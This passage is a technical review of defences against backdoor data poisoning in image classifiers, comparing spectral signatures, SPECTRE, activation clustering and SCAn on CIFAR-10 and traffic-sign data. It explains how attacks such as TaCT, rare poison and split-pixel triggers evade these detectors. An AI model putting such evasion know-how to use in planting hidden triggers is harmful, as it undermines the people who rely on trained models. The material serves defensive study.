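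The lemma also describes idealised populations, not finite training sets. Tran and colleagues prove a version for finite data that replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires a number of examples proportional to $(d \log n)/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the length of the activation vectors. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and 10% poison, that would be about half a million examples in one class, ignoring an unspecified constant, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training examples per class. So the lemma explains why the method can work, but doesn't guarantee any of the results below.

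However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed well short of it. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, including the worst case. It allows up to 10% of the data to lie more than 3.16 standard deviations from the mean, whereas a normal distribution has less than 0.2% there.

Measurements by Tran and colleagues show how wide the margin is in practice. They added 500 pictures of planes, labelled as birds, to the 5,000 real birds in CIFAR-10, and did the same with cars labelled as cats. The trigger was a single altered pixel. They then recorded the three largest singular values of each class, with and without the poison:

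| Class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes, the second and third values with poison are close to the first and second values without it, as we would expect if the poison had added a new longest direction and moved the old ones down a place.

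The planes also shifted the mean of the bird class by 6.2. Since they made up one eleventh of the class, their mean was 11 times as far from the birds' mean, or about 68. The birds' standard deviation (σ) along the direction in which they varied most was 1,194 divided by the square root of 5,000, or about 17. The two means were therefore about 4σ apart. The same calculation gives 5.6σ for cats and cars, while the lemma requires 8.1σ. Yet in each of the six tests with 500 planes labelled as birds or 500 cars labelled as cats, at most seven poisoned images remained after the removal step.

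### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments covered eight pairs of source and target classes, with a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. For each of 18 attacks, Tran and colleagues added either 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class. They measured attack success on 1,000 triggered test images from the source class.

Before the defence, the attack success rate was between 74% and nearly 100%. The removal step eliminated every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs and left at most 57 of 250 in the others. After retraining, the highest attack success rate was 8.3%, in a test where a network trained on clean data made the same mistake 8.0% of the time. In every run, the attack success rate after retraining was at most 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's rate for the same mistake. It was 2.0% in the run that left 57 poisoned images, so that number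 was evidently too small to maintain the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary test images remained between 92.2% and 93.0%, about the same as for a network trained on clean data.

Most of the surviving poison came from attacks that had not worked very well. More than four poisoned images survived in only six runs, all with attack success rates below 90%. Results for VGG, an older type of network, were similar. Fifteen of 18 runs left at most two poisoned images out of 500, and the other three were the only ones with attack success below 90%. A trigger that the network has only partly learned may have little effect on its activation vectors.

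Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and poisoning it with cars. This test is harder than it may seem because, by the formula for the mixture, two equal groups add a quarter of their squared distance to the variance, while poison that makes up one eleventh of a class adds only about a twelfth of its squared distance from the clean images. If cats and dogs lie in different directions from the cars, the cars would have to be about 1.7 times as far away as cats are from dogs to dominate the longest direction. They apparently were, because the method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. In eight more runs with pets labelled as cars, at most six poisoned images remained.

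An independent test of spectral signatures was less favourable. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used the same dataset and type of network, with a single pixel as the trigger and 500 poisoned images. For trucks labelled as deer, the method removed 471 of the 500, and attack success fell from 94% to 0.4%. But across ten pairs of classes, the number removed ranged from 195 to 491. Attack success after retraining was below 5% for four pairs and between 36% and 99% for the other six. All ten attacks had worked at least 94% of the time before the defence, so a weakly learned trigger can't explain the failures.

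Hayase and colleagues attribute such failures to clean data that vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates the poison. The direction in which the data vary most then has little to do with the poison. They designed SPECTRE to correct for this problem, which is more likely when there is less poison.

### The price of assuming a poison rate

The algorithm needs an upper limit on the amount of poison, which the defender has to guess. It also removes the same number of examples from every class, because it has no test for whether a class contains poison. If the defender allows for 500 poisoned images per class in CIFAR-10, or 10% of each class's clean images, the method deletes 750 images from each class. On a clean dataset, this removes 7,500 of 50,000 images, or 15%, with no benefit. If one class contains 500 poisoned images, at least 93% of the deleted images are still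 clean.

Tran and colleagues' retrained networks kept their accuracy, so CIFAR-10 seems to contain enough similar images to make up for the ones removed. Removing clean images could matter more in a smaller or more varied dataset. In a class without poison, the direction of greatest variation reflects natural differences between examples, and the most unusual examples get the highest scores. Deleting them may remove a rare kind of traffic sign, for example.

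Guessing too low is also risky. The method removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender guesses are poisoned, which allows for an imperfect ranking but can't make up for a guess of half the true number. If the attacker adds 500 images and the defender guesses 250, the method removes 375 from the class and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. In the truck and deer attack of Hayase and colleagues, 125 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of 63%.

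Software defaults can cause many more clean examples to be flagged. By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the expected share of poisoned data to 33% and multiplies it by 1.5, so it flags about half of every class as suspicious.

### Compared with activation clustering

Like activation clustering, the spectral method needs no trusted data. It keeps one dimension instead of about ten and ranks the examples along it instead of dividing them into two groups.

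A ranking doesn't require the poison to form a tidy group. The spectral score is highest for a small group far from the mean. A ranking also lets the defender choose how many examples to remove. If clustering mixes much of the poison with the clean data, the defender can't fix this by moving a threshold.

Relying on one dimension is riskier, though, because the spectral method finds poison only if it affects the direction of greatest variance. Chen and colleagues instead used ten directions along which the distribution of activations was least bell-shaped, and these could separate poison that the direction of greatest variance misses. Activation clustering also comes with tests for whether a class is poisoned.

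Hayase and colleagues compared the two methods on the ten single-pixel attacks with 500 poisoned images, removing 750 images each time. The spectral method caught more of the poison in nine of the ten. Unlike the original, their version of activation clustering compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, used knowledge of which group held more of the poison, and picked images from that group at random. The comparison is therefore better evidence about ranking images versus dividing them into groups than about the full method of Chen and colleagues.

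*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines spectral signatures with activation clustering to defend federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant's software flags every example that either method marks as suspicious. The spectral part flags scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average, so nobody has to guess the poison rate. However, this threshold would flag about 7% of a clean class whose scores followed a bell curve. Leaving out either method raised the attack success rate in eight of nine tests.

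## Can poison be found when it is rare or overlaps with clean data?

An attacker can defeat spectral signatures by using less poison. Hayase and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images in their single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 trucks and deer. The trigger started to work at around 64 poisoned images, but the spectral method failed when there were around 256 or fewer. With 125, it removed none. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that the method also missed most of the poison on other datasets, removing less than half on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and less than 30% on a set of German traffic signs.

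### When the longest direction misses the poison

The spectral method looks only at the direction in which a class varies most. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 4 along their longest direction, and 0.5 along another direction at right angles to it. The poisoned examples have the same spread but lie 5 units away along the second direction, which we can call the poison direction. The two groups are about seven standard deviations apart there, so they hardly overlap. If 10% of the class is poison, the variance of the whole class along the poison direction is

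$$0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 5^2 = 2.75$$

This is less than 4, so the spectral method projects every example onto the other direction, where clean and poisoned examples look alike.

Whitening with the covariance of the clean data solves the problem. The clean examples then have a variance of 1 in every direction, the distance between the groups grows from 5 to $5/\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 7.07, and the variance along the poison direction becomes

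$$1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 7.07^2 = 5.5$$

The variance in the other direction is only 1, so the longest direction now points at the poison.

However, the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and so doesn't know their covariance. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class doesn't help, because it rescales the poison direction using its full variance of 2.75. Both directions then have a variance of 1, so neither stands out.

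### How SPECTRE estimates the clean data

SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned class itself. It has four steps:

1. Project the activation vectors of the class onto its $k$ longest directions.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a method that tolerates some poison.
3. Whiten all the vectors with these estimates.
4. Score each example, and remove 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.

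The projection reduces the amount of data needed to estimate the covariance. The estimator in the next step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and 10% poison, that is more than a billion examples, far more than a CIFAR-10 class contains. Even with 20 dimensions, the formula gives 40,000, which is still larger than a class, so the estimator's guarantee doesn't strictly cover these experiments.

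If $k$ is too small, the projection may lose the poison direction, especially when the poison is rare and adds little variance. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also found that low poison rates call for more directions than high ones. If $k$ is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data contain many extreme values, which distort the estimate. Across their attacks, Hayase and colleagues found that a fixed $k$ of 20 removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. They therefore try every $k$ up to a limit and keep the one that gives the highest average score in the last step. This removed 98% on average and 87% in the worst case. They also choose the target class by highest average score, which gave the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

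The estimator comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupt. It first computes the covariance of all the data. If the data came from a single Gaussian distribution, this covariance would determine how much any quadratic combination of the coordinates varies. The estimator finds the combination whose variation most exceeds this prediction, deletes the examples with the most extreme values, and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when no combination varies much more than expected for a Gaussian. It works on differences between pairs of examples, which cancel out the unknown mean, and estimates the mean afterwards.

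### Scoring the whitened vectors

After whitening, the obvious score is the squared projection onto the longest direction, as in the spectral method. Another simple option is the squared length of the whole vector, which counts every direction equally. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score. For a whitened vector $\tilde h_i$,

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

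where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened class, $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is its largest variance in any direction, and $I$ is the covariance that clean data would have after perfect whitening. The matrix $Q$ gives each direction a weight that depends on how far its variance exceeds 1, and dividing by the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(Q)$, the sum of the weights, makes this a weighted average.

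$\alpha$ controls how much extra weight the score gives to the longest directions. At $\alpha = 0$ all weights are equal, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the longest direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In the worked example, the poison direction then gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of the other direction. A direction with half as much excess variance would get about 7 times the weight of that other direction.

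The following table from their experiments gives the number of poisoned images left after the removal step.

| Attack | Squared length ($\alpha = 0$) | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 8$ | Longest direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When poison is plentiful, detection works worst if it uses only the direction of greatest variation. The 500 poisoned images varied widely in many directions, which pulled that direction about 36 degrees away from the line between the two group means. The 62 poisoned images stood out in only one direction, so ordinary variation in all the others made them hard to detect by squared length.

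### Results with rare poison and split triggers

In the two-pixel and three-pixel attacks, the attacker tries to spread the poison over several directions by dividing the poisoned training images into groups and giving each group a different pixel. Test images carry all of these pixels at once, which makes the trigger stronger. The next table compares the two methods on trucks labelled as deer.

| Pixels | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Attack success after | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after |
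|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 91.4% | 495 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 34.8% | 122 | 0.0% |

SPECTRE almost completely closes this gap. It performed equally well when the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes, and in clean-label attacks it removed every poisoned image whenever the attack success rate was above 10%.

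Hayase and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance. They blame the rise from 63% to 83% on the spectral method, which had deleted only clean images. But with three pixels and 125 images, the figure fell from 62% to 35% after only clean images were deleted.

Results varied more on other classes. With a single pixel and 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed at least 493 in all ten pairs of classes. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed between 0 and 122, and in three of the ten pairs it removed no more than one. For one of those three, dogs and cats, the trigger still worked 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the clean and poisoned vectors had already merged before the layer they examined. If so, rescaling at the later layer could not separate them.

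SPECTRE still requires a guess at the amount of poison. As described, it also always picks one target class, so it would remove some images from a clean dataset and miss a second target class. But it removes images only from the class it picks, so it would delete only a tenth as many images from a clean CIFAR-10 as the spectral method.

### What a later proof adds

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gave the first proof that this kind of filtering works. They assume that the clean and the poisoned vectors of the target class each follow a Gaussian distribution, with the poison less spread out than the clean data in every direction. Let $\rho$ be the distance between the two means after whitening with the true clean covariance, and let $\xi$, which is less than 1, measure the relative spread of the poison. For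 any power $m$, if the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ is small enough, there are enough data and

$$\rho \geq c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi}$$

then with probability 9/10 the filter cuts the poisoned share from $\varepsilon$ to at most a constant times $\varepsilon^m$. The constant $c_m$ depends only on $m$.

For rare poison, this condition is much weaker than the one in the spectral signatures lemma, where the required distance grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the poisoned share of the class falls from 10% to 0.1%, the required distance grows tenfold under the lemma but at most 1.7 times under the new condition. The new condition also measures distance relative to the spread of the clean data along the poison direction, rather than along the direction where that spread is widest. However, the theorem needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ examples, which is 2.5 million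 for 50 dimensions and 10% poison.

Wang and colleagues also show that both whitening and the robust estimate are necessary for such a guarantee. They construct a class in which the clean data vary enormously in every direction but one, and put all the poison at a single point along that direction. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost at right angles to the poison, so the poison lands in the middle of the clean data and gets low scores. The filter then removes only clean examples, which raises the poisoned share. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole class gives every direction the same variance, so the program picks one by chance.

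Ordinary whitening works better in practice than the theory suggests. Hayase and colleagues tested versions of SPECTRE on the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images. It removed none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. For 500 poisoned images with faint stripes, the numbers were 19, 421 and 493. In one clean-label attack, ordinary whitening found all the poisoned images. The results probably differ from the theory because the proof covers projection onto a single direction, whereas the experiments used the quantum entropy score, which combines many directions. In the worked example, the poisoned mean would still lie 2.7 standard deviations from the class mean after ordinary whitening, and the clean mean only 0.3, so the poisoned vectors would tend to be longer even though no direction stands out.

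Removing nearly all the poison may also not be enough if training never stops. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning on handwritten characters with 15% malicious participants. They ran SPECTRE in every round, but it missed a little poison each time, and the attack success rate eventually reached 99%. They reduced the rate to 0.7% by training a second model on the filtered data, stopping its training early, and using its prediction whenever the main model predicted the target class.

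### When poison is no longer the minority

SPECTRE's robust estimator treats the smaller group as the corruption, so SPECTRE should perform worse as poison becomes more common. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that it did perform worse when the number of poisoned images rose from 500 to 5,000.

The same pattern appears in tests by Yang and colleagues, who gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found an average of 96% of the poisoned images in the eight attacks that poisoned at most about a sixth of the target class, but 67% in the four that poisoned a third or a half of it.

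On datasets with small classes, poison can outnumber the clean images. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 500 images, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the training set puts 1,000 poisoned images into a class with 500 clean ones. For a simple patch trigger at that rate, SPECTRE found 51% of the poison, while removing the same number of images from the class at random would have found 67%. The reported error rates imply that SPECTRE removed about 490 of the 500 clean images, so it evidently treated the clean images as the outliers. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this, and their average of 66% for SPECTRE on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence of how it handles rare poison.

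### A trigger that works on only one class

SPECTRE can only find poison that is separated from the clean data in some direction. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack designed to make poisoned and clean data overlap.

The first experiment used an ordinary backdoor in a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic signs. The attack added a trigger to 200 images of one kind of sign, 0.5% of the training set, and changed their labels to the target class. The network then assigned 55% of all triggered test images to that class, although most of these images showed kinds of signs that had never appeared with the trigger in training. The network had mostly learned to react to the trigger, whatever sign it was on.

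A source-specific backdoor works only on images from a chosen source class. For example, a face recognition system might mistake a corrupt administrator for the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but correctly recognise everyone else who wears it. Tang and colleagues planted such a backdoor with a targeted contamination attack (TaCT), which uses two kinds of altered images. Attack images come from the source class and have the trigger and the target label. Cover images come from other classes and have the trigger but keep their correct labels.

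The attack needs few cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. When attack images made up 2% of the training set and cover images 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97% of test images from the source class and 12% of those from other classes. With 1% cover images, the figures were 98% and 5%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which triggered images from outside the source classes also keep their true labels, and reports that this attack significantly weakens a wide range of defences.

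The cover images change what the network has to learn. With an ordinary backdoor, the network could learn to add the same fixed vector to the activations of any image with the trigger. A large enough shift towards the target class would work on every image, but it would also make the poisoned activations easy to spot because they all share it. With cover images, the same shift would also send a triggered yield sign to the target class, which training penalises. The network therefore has to detect the combination of the trigger and the source class, which a fixed shift cannot do. It can detect the combination in its earlier layers and pass on an activation vector much like that of a genuine member of the target class. The vectors need not be that similar, though, because the last step only needs them to give the right label.

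Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along the two directions in which it varied most. The attack images were separate from the clean images under an ordinary backdoor but overlapped with them under TaCT. They then ran activation clustering on more than a thousand backdoored traffic sign networks, using the silhouette score to decide which classes were poisoned. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, the method wrongly flagged none of the clean classes under the ordinary attack and 77.5% of them under TaCT. On CIFAR-10, that share rose from zero to 21%.

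### One group or two?

Activation clustering judges each class by itself. Tang and colleagues' answer to TaCT is SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer, which uses the other classes to work out how much a clean class ought to vary. It treats each activation vector $r$ as a sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$, the same for all its members, and $\epsilon$ is the variation of the individual example. In face recognition, the identity would be a person's features and the variation would be pose, lighting and expression. The central assumption is that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. People smile in much the same way whoever they are, so we can learn what smiling does from some faces and apply it to others.

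SCAn uses a small set of clean images from all classes to estimate $S_\epsilon$, the covariance of the variation that the classes share. It then tests whether each class in the training set is better explained by a single Gaussian with covariance $S_\epsilon$ or by a mixture of two such Gaussians with different centres. It finds the best two centres with a procedure very close to k-means on data whitened using $S_\epsilon$.

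The comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the data fit two groups than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r} \left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\epsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_j)^\top S_\epsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\right]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$. In other words, $J_t$ is the drop in total squared distance when the class gets two centres instead of one. Even a clean class fits two centres better, so SCAn doesn't compare $J_t$ with zero. It adjusts the scores for the number of free parameters, takes the median over all classes, and flags a class whose score lies more than about 7.4 typical deviations from it.

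On the same traffic sign networks, again with a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes under TaCT. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged no clean classes. It also worked on ImageNet and a face dataset, with four different triggers.

SCAn needs clean data, unlike activation clustering and SPECTRE. Tang and colleagues mostly used clean sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, but 0.3% was enough to detect TaCT in one series of tests. SCAn still found the target class when 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

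### Where SCAn breaks down

The assumption of shared variation is most plausible for faces and traffic signs, and Tang and colleagues present SCAn for such tasks. They found exceptions even among faces, where people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still far below the poisoned ones. A class that merges cats and dogs as "pets" would presumably be a harder case, since it consists of two groups.

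Comparing classes also requires most of them to be clean. When Tang and colleagues planted eight or more triggers, each with its own target class, SCAn missed some of the targets unless it had more clean data. With a clean set of 18%, it could handle triggers targeting 21 of the 43 traffic sign classes. Attacking more than half of the classes would break the comparison, but it also weakens the attack. On ImageNet, accuracy on normal images fell from 76% to 71%, and attack success fell from 99% to 58%.

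Rare poison is a more practical problem. If a class is a single bell-shaped cloud, cutting it through the middle lowers the squared distance to the cluster centers by about 0.64 per example. Separating a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ whose mean is $D$ standard deviations from the clean mean lowers it by about $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$. Separating the poison is the better cut when $D$ exceeds 2.7 for 10% poison, or 8 for 1% poison. Otherwise the clustering cuts the clean data in half, and the poisoned class looks like a clean one.

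Later tests fit this calculation fairly well. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) found that SCAn missed some of the poison on CIFAR-10 but was perfect on two datasets with hundreds of poisoned examples. When Yang and colleagues gave SCAn 30 clean images per class, it identified the target class in all nine attacks in which more than half of that class was poisoned, and caught at least 95% of the poison each time. It identified the target class in only one of the eight CIFAR-10 attacks that poisoned about a sixth of the class or less. SPECTRE shows roughly the opposite pattern, doing better when poison is a small share of the target class and worse when it is the majority.

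Results for the same attack also differ widely between studies. The WaNet attack slightly warps an image as its trigger. SCAn found 90% of WaNet's poison on CIFAR-10 in the test by Yang and colleagues, and none in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023).

The most surprising result of Yang and colleagues is that SCAn failed to identify the target class of TaCT, the attack it was designed to detect. It failed on CIFAR-10, on the similar CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images, as Tang and colleagues had, but a different network and 300 clean images instead of 1,000. Three hundred images are too few to estimate the covariance of vectors with several hundred numbers, which may explain that failure. A shortage of clean images can't easily explain the other two failures,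 where SCAn had 3,000 and 6,000.

SPECTRE found between 85% and 92% of the TaCT poison on the same three datasets. It had the advantage of being given the target class and the number of poisoned images, but it could not have ranked the poison so well if the poisoned and clean activations had been inseparable. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separate in other directions.

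## Why do poisoned examples group together?

Training pushes a network to give poisoned and clean examples the same label, but it doesn't determine whether their activation vectors are similar. For example, a network's last hidden layer might have only three neurons, which respond to features of planes, cars and birds. A clean plane produces the vector (4, 0, 0), a clean car (0, 4, 0) and a clean bird (0, 0, 4), and the network picks the class with the largest number. An attacker adds a trigger to some planes and cars and labels them as birds.

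The network could learn to erase the plane and car features whenever it detects the trigger, and produce (0, 0, 4). The poisoned examples would be indistinguishable from real birds. Or it could learn to add (0, 0, 8), which would put triggered planes at (4, 0, 8) and triggered cars at (0, 4, 8), each about 5.7 units from the real birds. In either case, the "bird" score exceeds the next highest by 4, as it does for a real bird, so training on the labels does little to favor one solution over the other.

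Real networks usually seem to learn something closer to the second solution. Researchers have offered three explanations: training amplifies the trigger, poisoned examples keep features of their source class, or the network learns the backdoor as a separate task. More than one can be true. In the example, the 8 is an amplified trigger and the 4 is left over from the source class.

### Amplification of the trigger

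Tran and colleagues argue that training encourages a classifier to amplify any signal that predicts the label, and in most attacks the trigger predicts it perfectly. The signal also has to be strong because an image of a plane with the trigger added still looks like a plane, and the trigger must outweigh that evidence to produce the attacker's label.

This would explain why the spectral method fails on pixels, where a small trigger is a tiny part of the variation between photographs. Tran and colleagues checked whether the random flips and shifts they applied to training images caused this, since these move the trigger around. The method still failed on pixels when they left out the flips and shifts.

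Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out the amplification exactly for a very small model. Its output is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

where the squared term responds to how far the input $x$ extends along a direction $u$. The clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of the source class by a trigger of size $A$, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and relabels it. On clean data, the best value of $\beta$ is zero. With a little poison, and $u$ pointing along the trigger, it becomes proportional to $\pi A^2$, so the poison alone switches on a trigger detector.

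On a triggered input, this detector's contribution is proportional to $\pi A^4$, while a purely linear classifier's response is proportional to $\pi A^2$. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore multiplies the response by 16 instead of 4. If the attacker uses a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong to produce the same response in a linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the model with the detector.

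Seddik and Seddik set $u$ by hand in their main analysis. When they learned $u$ during training instead, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They measured attack success, not how activations group, so their results support the claim that training amplifies triggers, but not the further claim that this amplification is why poisoned examples separate.

### Features left over from the source class

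Chen and colleagues start from the fact that a backdoored network must still distinguish real planes from real birds, so it has to produce different activations for plane features and bird features. A triggered plane still has plane features, so its activations should differ from those of a real bird. Nothing requires the network to separate different kinds of bird, so a clean class should look more like a single group.

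One example is a class that merged 7s, 8s and 9s and was poisoned with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. In a three-dimensional plot, the poisoned digits lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less clearly separated from one another, presumably because the network was never trained to distinguish them. This is a single plot from a small network, but we would not expect poison to lie near its source class from amplification alone.

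Leftover features also explain why clustering the raw pixels of handwritten digits worked fairly well when a third of each class was poisoned. A 9 labelled as 0 still looks like a 9, so its pixels differ from those of real 0s even though training hasn't amplified the difference.

### A separate shortcut

Qi and colleagues discuss the possibility that the network learns a shortcut, a rule that uses only the trigger. Recognising birds and recognising a yellow square are nearly unrelated tasks, so the network need not produce similar activations for them.

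Several findings fit this account. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which the next few sentences draw on, tested nine attacks that each poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that in every case, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and faster still when more of the data was poisoned. The trigger is evidently easier to learn than the contents of the pictures.

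The two tasks also interfere little with each other. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that the two tasks' gradients are orthogonal, so a small training step that improves the backdoor has almost no effect on clean performance. The same research argued that a thoroughly poisoned network implements its backdoor as an affine map. Adding a fixed vector, as in the bird example, is the simplest kind of affine map. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), existing defences are particularly vulnerable to attacks that lack these properties.

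Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, measure how different the two tasks are. They treat a task as a distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and define the distance between the clean task $P$ and the backdoor task $B$ as

$$d(P, B) = \sup_{h}\left(E_P[h(x,y)] - E_B[h(x,y)]\right)$$

where $h$ can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if some function can tell them apart perfectly. Across four datasets and six detection methods, backdoors at a greater distance were easier to detect. This fits the shortcut account, though the distance describes inputs and labels, and two distant tasks could in principle still produce similar activations.

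### Images with nothing but the trigger

If the network reacts to the trigger by itself, the trigger should work even on images that belong to no class. Tang and colleagues tested this with their ordinary traffic sign backdoor. Its 200 poisoned images all came from one source class, but it worked on 55% of all triggered signs. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class, compared with 99.6% of triggered images from the source class.

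The result supports amplification and the shortcut over leftover features, since a random image has no source class. But the contents of a picture still matter, because the trigger worked on only about half of the real signs. A picture of a yield sign provides much more evidence against the target class than a random image does.

The trigger overcame this evidence more often when the poisoned images came from more classes. With 2,000 poisoned images from one source class, the trigger worked on 67.1% of images from all classes, compared with 95.8% when the same number came from ten source classes. When the poisoned images come from many classes, the trigger is the only thing they share, so the contents of the picture are a less useful clue.

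Tang and colleagues plotted a network's activations for clean images from the target class and for images from two source classes with the trigger added. In a clean network, the three groups were easy to separate. In a backdoored network, the two groups with the trigger partly merged but stayed apart from the clean images. Features left over from the source classes would keep those two groups apart, so the trigger seems to have influenced the activations more than those features did.

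### Training without labels

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compares ordinary training with self-supervised training, in which the network learns from the images without seeing their labels. In two-dimensional plots, the poisoned images formed a group of their own when the network was trained with labels, but lay close to clean images of their true class when it was trained without them.

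The trigger therefore groups the poisoned examples only when it helps to predict a label, as the amplification and shortcut explanations both imply. However, the network trained without labels would also place a plane labelled as a bird among the planes, far from the birds, so features left over from the source class can separate dirty-label poison from its target class even without the trigger. But if the poison came from nine classes, these features would scatter it among nine groups.

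If leftover features are the main cause, clean-label attacks should separate poorly, because the poisoned pictures belong to the target class. The evidence conflicts. The same plots show clean-label poison forming its own group, and Qi and colleagues also found clear separation. But in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that clean-label poison gradually merged with the target class. They added random noise inside the network during training, which might explain the difference. Clean-label attacks are also an imperfect test, because the distortion can give a picture features of other classes.

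### Which backdoors separate less?

The explanations suggest that poisoned images should separate less from clean ones if the network has learned the backdoor weakly, because the trigger's signal is then small. They should also separate less if the backdoor depends on the contents of the picture as well as the trigger, because the network can't rely on a simple shortcut. Qi and colleagues provide data on both predictions. They used 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 for each attack and computed the silhouette score of the division between clean and poisoned images in the target class.

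| Attack | Trigger | Attack success | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 99.9% | 0.47 |
| Dynamic | Pattern that varies with the image | 97.5% | 0.44 |
| TaCT | Trigger that works on one source class | 96.5% | 0.29 |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern that varies with the image | 95.3% | 0.39 |
| Clean-label | Trigger on distorted images of the target class | 93.6% | 0.40 |
| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 89.0% | 0.26 |

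If TaCT is excluded, attacks with lower success rates almost always have lower silhouette scores. This pattern is based on only five attacks, whose triggers differ in many other ways, but it agrees with Tran and colleagues' finding that most of the poisoned examples their method missed came from weakly learned backdoors.

TaCT separates much less than its success rate would suggest, which supports the prediction about content. Still, its poisoned images remained visibly apart from the clean ones when Qi and colleagues trained with standard data augmentation. A strong backdoor doesn't have to separate strongly, because two attacks that they designed to prevent separation scored only about 0.1, even though one succeeded 97.5% of the time.

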